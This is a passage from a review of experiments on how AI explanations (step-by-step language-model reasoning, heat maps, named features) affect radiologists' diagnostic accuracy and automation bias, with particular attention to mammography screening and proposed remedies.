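Language models can explain a diagnosis in prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several formats for these explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist read 20 cases with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a diagnosis for each. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles for doctors. GPT-4, now an older model, generated the advice.

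The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group had no AI, one saw a short answer with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and one saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The groups that saw the short answer or the list of five were not significantly more accurate than the group without AI.

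The 7.2 points may not all come from the explanation, because asking the model to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. If radiologists were right 90% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong (illustrative figures), one more correct diagnosis by the model among the 20 cases would raise their accuracy by 3 points.

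Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the advantage over the short answer remained significant (p = 0.016). Then they kept only the cases where the formats were all correct or all wrong. The step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the short-answer group 89.6%, and the explanation no longer had a significant effect. The second check compares the formats more fairly but uses fewer cases.

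The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list of five, the model's first choice counts as its diagnosis in this table.

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
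| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

According to the paper, explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and about the same share of those that came with only the short answer. They also don't seem to have judged the advice by checking its reasoning, because they accepted 94.0% of the right diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation. They may have recognized the diagnosis as right once they read it. These comparisons are rough because the errors and the cases they occurred on differed between formats.

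The list of five diagnoses did worst when the first one was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named diseases can seem complete, so readers stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each explanation. The overall figures for the skin experiments and the 113 radiologists are changes in balanced accuracy.

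| Readers and images | Change to the display | Overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, skin | Features and outlines added | +0.9 | About +2 | −4.8 |
| 76 dermatologists, skin | Feature and location added | +2.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 20 radiologists, lung CT | Features added | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 113 radiologists, chest X-rays | Heat map added | +4.7 | +9.7 | −6.9 |
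| 220 physicians, chest X-rays | Boxes instead of an example image | +5.0 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| 117 non-specialists, chest X-rays | Arrows added | Not tested | +5.7 | Not tested |
| 106 radiologists, chest X-rays | Arrows added | Not tested | +3.4 | Not tested |
| 101 radiologists in four groups, CT and MRI | Step-by-step reasoning instead of a short answer | +7.2 | +0.7 or +12.8 | Not reported |

None of the three declines in the last column is convincing by itself, because each reader saw only a few errors. But all three go in the same direction, and accuracy rose in every experiment that reported results for right advice. If explanations work mainly by persuading readers, the gain in accuracy depends partly on how accurate the AI is. By the accuracy formula, a 10-point rise in agreement adds about 6 points of accuracy with the first skin system, which was right 81% of the time, and 8 points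 with the chest X-ray system, which was right 90% of the time.

The gain also depends on how much good advice readers rejected without the explanation. The radiologists who saw only a score accepted 72.4% of the AI's correct answers, so there was plenty of room for the heat map to increase acceptance. In the language-model experiment, radiologists already accepted 90.1% of correct diagnoses with a sound short answer, and step-by-step reasoning raised this by less than one percentage point.

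The type of explanation probably matters too. A box or an arrow shows the reader where to look and takes almost no time to understand. A feature name has to be read and compared with the image, and the reader may not agree that it applies. But no experiment here compared marks with feature names using the same group of readers, the same AI and the same cases, so the larger gains with marks could have other causes. Both skin systems also outlined the features they named, so the effect of the words can't be separated from that of the outlines.

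Expertise does not consistently change how much doctors gain from explanations. In the first skin experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the features (a correlation of 0.2), but there was no such relationship in the second. When arrows were the explanation, the non-specialists gained more, though this may be due to chance. In the experiment with boxes and example images, radiologists did better with boxes only when the AI's stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did better with them only when it was high.

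### Which findings could apply to mammograms

Doctors agreed more often with an AI when its output came with an explanation. This could well happen in mammography too, since it happened with skin lesions and chest X-rays and with several kinds of display. The pattern in the first skin experiment, where confidence and trust rose but accuracy barely changed, could well carry over too.

The circuit-board result is more hopeful, since it suggests that explanations may expose errors when people can check them easily. If so, explanations should help more for some mammogram features than for others. Radiologists agree well on whether calcifications are present, so they should be able to reject a false report of calcifications fairly easily. They agree much less on architectural distortion, and a radiologist who cannot see a reported distortion may wonder whether she has missed it. None of these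 experiments tested this prediction.

The gains seen with skin images are unlikely to be the same size in breast screening. Half of the lesions in the second skin experiment were melanomas, whereas cancer is rare in breast screening. A dermoscopic image also shows one lesion that somebody has already chosen to examine, while a screening radiologist has to search four images for a cancer that is usually not there. A mark that shows where to look could therefore be more useful in screening than it is on skin, and a false mark could be more disruptive.

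The heat map helped radiologists reading chest X-rays only by reducing false alarms, which screening programmes also want to do. But when those radiologists saw only the score, they reported lesions on about a third of the clear X-rays. Standard reading of mammograms in the MASAI trial produced far fewer false alarms, so a heat map would have fewer to prevent. Radiologists provided the boxes and arrows in the other X-ray experiments, so these were probably more accurate than a network's heat maps of mammograms would be.

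The results for non-specialists have little bearing on experienced screening readers, though they may be relevant to trainees. The language-model result is the hardest to apply to screening, because the radiologists had to name a disease from a history and a scan, and a written explanation could remind them of a condition they had not considered. A screening radiologist is already looking for cancer and needs to decide whether a particular spot is suspicious enough to recall the woman.

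## What do explanations do when the AI is wrong?

An AI's diagnosis can be right or wrong, and so can the features shown to explain it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) named the four combinations. The mammogram examples in the table are invented.

| Name | Diagnosis | Features | Example | Likely effect on the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Right | Right | "Malignant, spiculated mass". The woman has cancer and the spicules are visible. | Accepts a right diagnosis |
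| Confusing | Right | Wrong | "Malignant, microcalcification". The cancer shows only as a faint distortion, and there are no calcifications. | May reject a right diagnosis |
| Revealing | Wrong | Wrong | "Malignant, spiculated mass". The lines are crossing strands of normal tissue. | Has a reason to reject a wrong diagnosis |
| Misleading | Wrong | Right | "Benign, circumscribed mass". The edge is smooth, but the mass is a new cancer. | May accept a wrong diagnosis |

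In the revealing case, the radiologist should be able to catch the error from the features, because she can look for the spicules and find none. In the misleading case, she can't catch it by checking the features on the screen, because the edge really is smooth and a smooth edge fits a benign diagnosis. She needs something that the display leaves out, such as an earlier mammogram with nothing in that spot. The cancer that MVMT missed in patient B is a revealing case, but only for a radiologist who sees the calcifications herself.

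When an AI shows a wrong feature, its diagnosis may still be more likely right than wrong. Suppose an AI gets 850 of 1,000 diagnoses right, and the features it shows are right in 80% of those cases and in half of the other 150. The features are then wrong in 245 cases, but the diagnosis is right in 170 of them. A radiologist who overruled the AI every time she found a wrong feature would be right in 755 cases, compared with 850 if she accepted every diagnosis. She would do better to look at the mammogram again when she finds a wrong feature.

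### Wrong advice without an explanation

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how radiologists respond to wrong advice given without an explanation. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a supposed AI that suggested a BI-RADS category for each. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

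| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about five or six, and the inexperienced ones for two or three. If these rates apply to the whole set of 40, the three groups, from least to most experienced, were right about 62%, 64% and 71% of the time, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion.

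The inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed when the AI suggested a category that was too high. Their average bias score for these suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, this kind of error leads to unnecessary follow-up and biopsies.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment did not test radiologists without AI suggestions for comparison. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the drop of 37 to 60 points may not be entirely due to the suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment with 92 radiologists found a similar gap and has the same weakness.

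A later experiment, which used a commercial AI, did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led from the University of Nottingham had 10 readers judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks on the images. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But for the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

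Both changes would occur if the AI made readers recall fewer women overall. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found such a shift. Three Swedish radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. They read in pairs and discussed doubtful cases. With the AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI's cut-off came from ordinary screening, where readers recall few women, and the radiologists' own cut-off moved towards it. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

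### Text, heat maps, or both

Kayser and colleagues used chest X-rays to test what explanations add to an AI's suggestions. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read such images, though the team did not set out to recruit specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions presented in random order: the AI's suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

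The network that produced the text had learned from radiologists' reports, so it described evidence such as the location and size of an abnormality. It chose a diagnosis first and then generated text for it, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Three radiologists checked the suggestions and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness. The score measures whether the explanation fits the patient, so an explanation can score well without reflecting what the network did.

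Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. If an AI is right 70% of the time and agreement rises by 3.5 points for both right and wrong suggestions, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.4 points, which would be easy to miss in an average.

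Text explanations did the most harm when the AI's suggestion was wrong but the text was relatively correct. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs and gave explanations that the radiologists had rated highly.

Text also made participants more accurate in the confusing case, where the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Their accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a heat map, and 5.7 points higher than with both together. So they tended to accept a suggestion that came with text even when the text was poor, which helps when the suggestion is right.

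The effect of heat maps depended more on their quality. In the misleading and confusing cases together, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with the suggestion alone. Text and a heat map together did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where they raised accuracy over the suggestion alone by 6.3 or 4.3 points (the paper reports both figures). Either way, participants seem to have used the two explanations together to judge whether the AI was right.

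The participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked the AI with text highest and the one with heat maps lowest. They also estimated that the heat-map version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although both used the same classifier.

The team registered its plans in advance and everyone used all four displays, which makes the study stronger. However, it reports most p-values for these differences only as below 0.05, before any adjustment for the number of comparisons. The readers were also less specialized than screening radiologists. A list such as "spiculated mass, clearly visible" may be less persuasive than the text in this experiment because it is shorter and makes no argument.

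### Wrong categories and heat maps in mammography

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a 2026 paper in *European Radiology* from a team led by Filippo Pesapane, comes closest in breast imaging to testing what explanations do when the AI's advice is wrong. According to the headline of AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, AI can also make the error more persuasive. That warning applies to the AI's recommendation, since the explanations in this experiment seemed to make errors less persuasive.

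Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding, and in the other half they judged the images first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

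| When the radiologist saw the wrong recommendation | Followed it, recommendation alone | Followed it, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After a first judgement | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The error rate was 36.1% without heat maps and 17.8% with them, but the estimated effect in the team's statistical model is smaller. When the recommendation came first, the odds of following wrong advice were 0.56 times as high with heat maps as without. Applied to the 36.1% rate, that would give an error rate of about 24% with heat maps.

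The fixed order is one reason for caution, because the radiologists had already read the same examinations twice before they saw the heat maps.

How the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They changed the final category, and if the heat maps came from the unaltered network, the maps still reflected a sound analysis. For example, if the network found a spiculated mass and rated it 5, the researchers could lower the rating to 4, but the map would still mark the mass. When a real network misses a distortion, its heat map probably won't mark it either. The heat maps in the experiment may therefore have helped radiologists resist wrong advice more than a real network's maps would.

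Some of the radiologists who saw the AI's advice before deciding, and appeared to follow it, might have chosen the category it suggested anyway, since radiologists often differ by one category. This is less of a problem for cases where radiologists had already given the right answer and then changed it.

The two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 41.7% of cases when it came first, and the two most experienced did so in 30.0%. With heat maps, the least experienced pair's rate fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six. Each group had only two people, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of experience in general.

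On the examinations with unaltered recommendations, radiologists were 86.2% accurate unaided and 90.1% accurate with the AI and heat maps. This comparison does not separate the effect of the maps from that of the recommendations. Half of the examinations showed cancer, so none of these rates would apply directly to screening. The radiologists saw no named features, so the experiment did not test whether a term such as "spiculated" would have protected them as well as a heat map did.

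That leaves a conflict with the chest X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the AI's errors. It used an AI's own errors and showed each radiologist only one type of display, so it is better evidence of what happens when an AI is really wrong. But the AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 images each radiologist saw, and the difference could be due to chance.

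### Why might an explanation hide an error?

Marks may draw a reader's attention to one place and away from others. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an invented example of a reader who is satisfied by a spiculated lesion that the AI has marked, stops searching, and misses a second cancer elsewhere in the breast. Named features could have the same effect, especially in a display like MVMT's, which gives only one sign per image.

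The Nottingham team's eye-tracking data provide some support for this. When readers used the AI, they fixated less often in cases where it had missed a cancer (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it). AuntMinnie reports that their fixations in these cases were also shorter (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56). *Automation bias in action* (2026), an abstract of the work, gives the same two durations for the AI's false alarms.

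Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the visual search contracted, but the measured contraction was small. Fixations were about 6% less frequent and 4% shorter, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. The study measured the effect of the AI's marks and did not compare explanations, so it does not show that an explanation would narrow the search further.

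Another possibility is that readers look for evidence that confirms the suggestion. Someone who reads "malignant, spiculated mass" may search for lines around a shadow and find some in normal tissue. Kayser and colleagues' result for wrong answers accompanied by relatively correct text fits this idea, but it has a simpler explanation. In their data, better explanations usually accompanied right answers, so a participant who found the text accurate and became more confident in the suggestion was making a reasonable inference that happened to be wrong. To tell whether readers were seeking confirmation or making this inference, researchers would need to record what they look for after seeing the explanation.

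Explanations may also persuade because they look thorough. In support of this idea, participants rated text highest on all five qualities that Kayser and colleagues asked about, and followed it even when it was poor. But participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw a heat map with the text than when they saw text alone, so the amount of explanation cannot be the whole cause. Fluent wording may be persuasive by itself, while a heat map in an implausible place gives the reader a reason for doubt.

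### Showing when the AI is uncertain

In an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several remedies that his experiment did not test. Systems could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach radiologists how the systems produce those outputs, and radiologists could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions.

At the society's conference in December 2026, Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a more elaborate way of showing uncertainty. Their framework, as described in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), sorts mammograms into three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the rule-in zone, and a negative result is reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the suggestion is that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

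| Reading | Sensitivity | Share of cleared women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The comparison with unassisted reading suggests that doctors tested the framework, but Hall does not say how many did. Elsewhere, the article gives the sensitivity as 93%. Specificity and overall AUROC did not differ significantly from those of unassisted reading, and Bahl called for larger reader studies.

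The right-hand column shows that the test was very different from screening. A third of the women cleared in unassisted reading had cancer, which could happen only in a set with a very high proportion of cancers. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of women have no cancer.

The zones show the radiologist when to ignore the AI, which a single score does not. But they could make matters worse when the AI is confidently wrong, because a cancer missed in the rule-out zone would be labelled a reliable result. Hall gives no results for such cases. In the first skin experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians trusted confident and uncertain predictions about equally, which is another reason for doubt. Simply telling radiologists to rely on their own judgement may work better than a certainty score, but none of these studies compared the two on the same readers.

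### Asking the radiologist to judge first

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output and says this is the easiest way to avoid anchoring on its answer. His team tested both orders on doctors and found that the order made little difference. The radiologists followed wrong recommendations in 65 of 180 cases when they saw the recommendation first and in 61 of 180 when they judged the images first. With heat maps, the counts were 32 and 31.

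The second rate counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first answer, so the two rates are not quite comparable. With 180 cases in each group, a true difference of about 10 points in either direction is also possible. Still, there is no sign in these figures that judging first solves the problem. Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their answers. In the dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, professionals who had answered wrongly seldom adopted the AI's right answer.

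If the software records radiologists' initial and final judgements, the hospital can also count how often the AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one, and a radiologist can review those cases.

### Showing features before the diagnosis

A system could display "irregular mass, indistinct margin" and withhold the word "malignant" until the radiologist has checked the features. She would then judge them without knowing which diagnosis they were meant to support. This might make her less likely to look for confirmation, but accurate features that suggest the wrong diagnosis would still be misleading.

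The closest tests on doctors are the checklist experiments by Getty, D'Orsi and colleagues, in which radiologists rated a mammogram's features before seeing a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. The radiologists became more accurate, but they had rated the features themselves, so the benefit may not apply when a computer shows them the features.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also recorded which signs of cancer the radiologists noted before seeing the AI's output. Two radiologists shared the role of first reader, and the table shows how often the first reader changed from "suspicious" to "not suspicious" after seeing the output. The last column counts only women who had cancer.

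| Signs the reader had noted | Changed to "not suspicious" | Changed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25% (40 of 162) | 10% (17 of 162) |
| Two | 22% (23 of 105) | 7% (7 of 105) |
| Three or more | 7% (4 of 58) | 2% (1 of 58) |

A radiologist who has identified three signs may be less likely to abandon a correct opinion when the AI disagrees. But a cancer with three signs is also easier for the AI to detect, and if the AI detected it, it would not have contradicted her. The percentages include every examination that the radiologist had called suspicious, whether or not the AI disagreed, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

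The type of sign seems to matter less than the paper claims. The paper reports that wrong changes were more common for subtle signs such as distortion than for calcifications, but the first reader made them at similar rates, in 6% of distortion cases and 5% of calcification cases. This reader made more changes overall for distortion (29% of cases, compared with 8% for calcifications), but most of the changes for distortion were correct.

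### Flagging contradictions

Software could also compare the features with the diagnosis and warn the radiologist if they conflict, for example if the AI outputs both "benign" and "spiculated mass". Kyono and colleagues expected radiologists to notice such mismatches themselves, but did not test this with doctors or on their existing data.

The flag would miss any error in which the features and the diagnosis agree. This includes both the misleading case in the table of four and the revealing one, where "malignant" and "spiculated mass" match each other but not the image.

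Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and its features contradict the diagnosis in 30 of the wrong cases and 45 of the 900 right ones. If the software flagged these contradictions, 40% of the 75 flagged diagnoses would be wrong, compared with 10% of all diagnoses, so a flag would be a useful warning. However, 70 errors would remain among the 925 unflagged cases, or about 7.6%, so the absence of a flag should reassure the radiologist very little.

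The network's design also affects what a flag can detect. Separate outputs for the features and the diagnosis can contradict each other. Text that a language model writes to justify a finished diagnosis, as in MedCBR, will probably contradict the diagnosis less often, even when it is wrong.

Experiments suggest that a visible contradiction in an AI's output does not always change people's decisions. In the lung CT experiment by Ewals and colleagues, radiologists lost trust in an AI whose features and predictions did not seem to match, but they did not change their assessments more often. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment ignored disagreements between the AI's two assessments. An explicit warning about the mismatch might have more effect, but neither experiment included one.

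### Changing what the AI marks

The Nottingham team suggests that manufacturers set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss a false mark but are less likely to find a cancer that the AI left unmarked. The eye-tracking experiment supports this reasoning, but its readers used the AI at only one setting.

More marks would also take more time to review. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, and the team advises against increasing the number of marks. A lower cut-off would normally produce more marks, so manufacturers could follow both pieces of advice only with a more accurate AI. Adding named features to each mark would give the radiologist more to read and check. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, readers took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the AI's suggestion alone and 43.1 seconds with text and a heat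 map, the combination that best helped them judge whether the AI was right.
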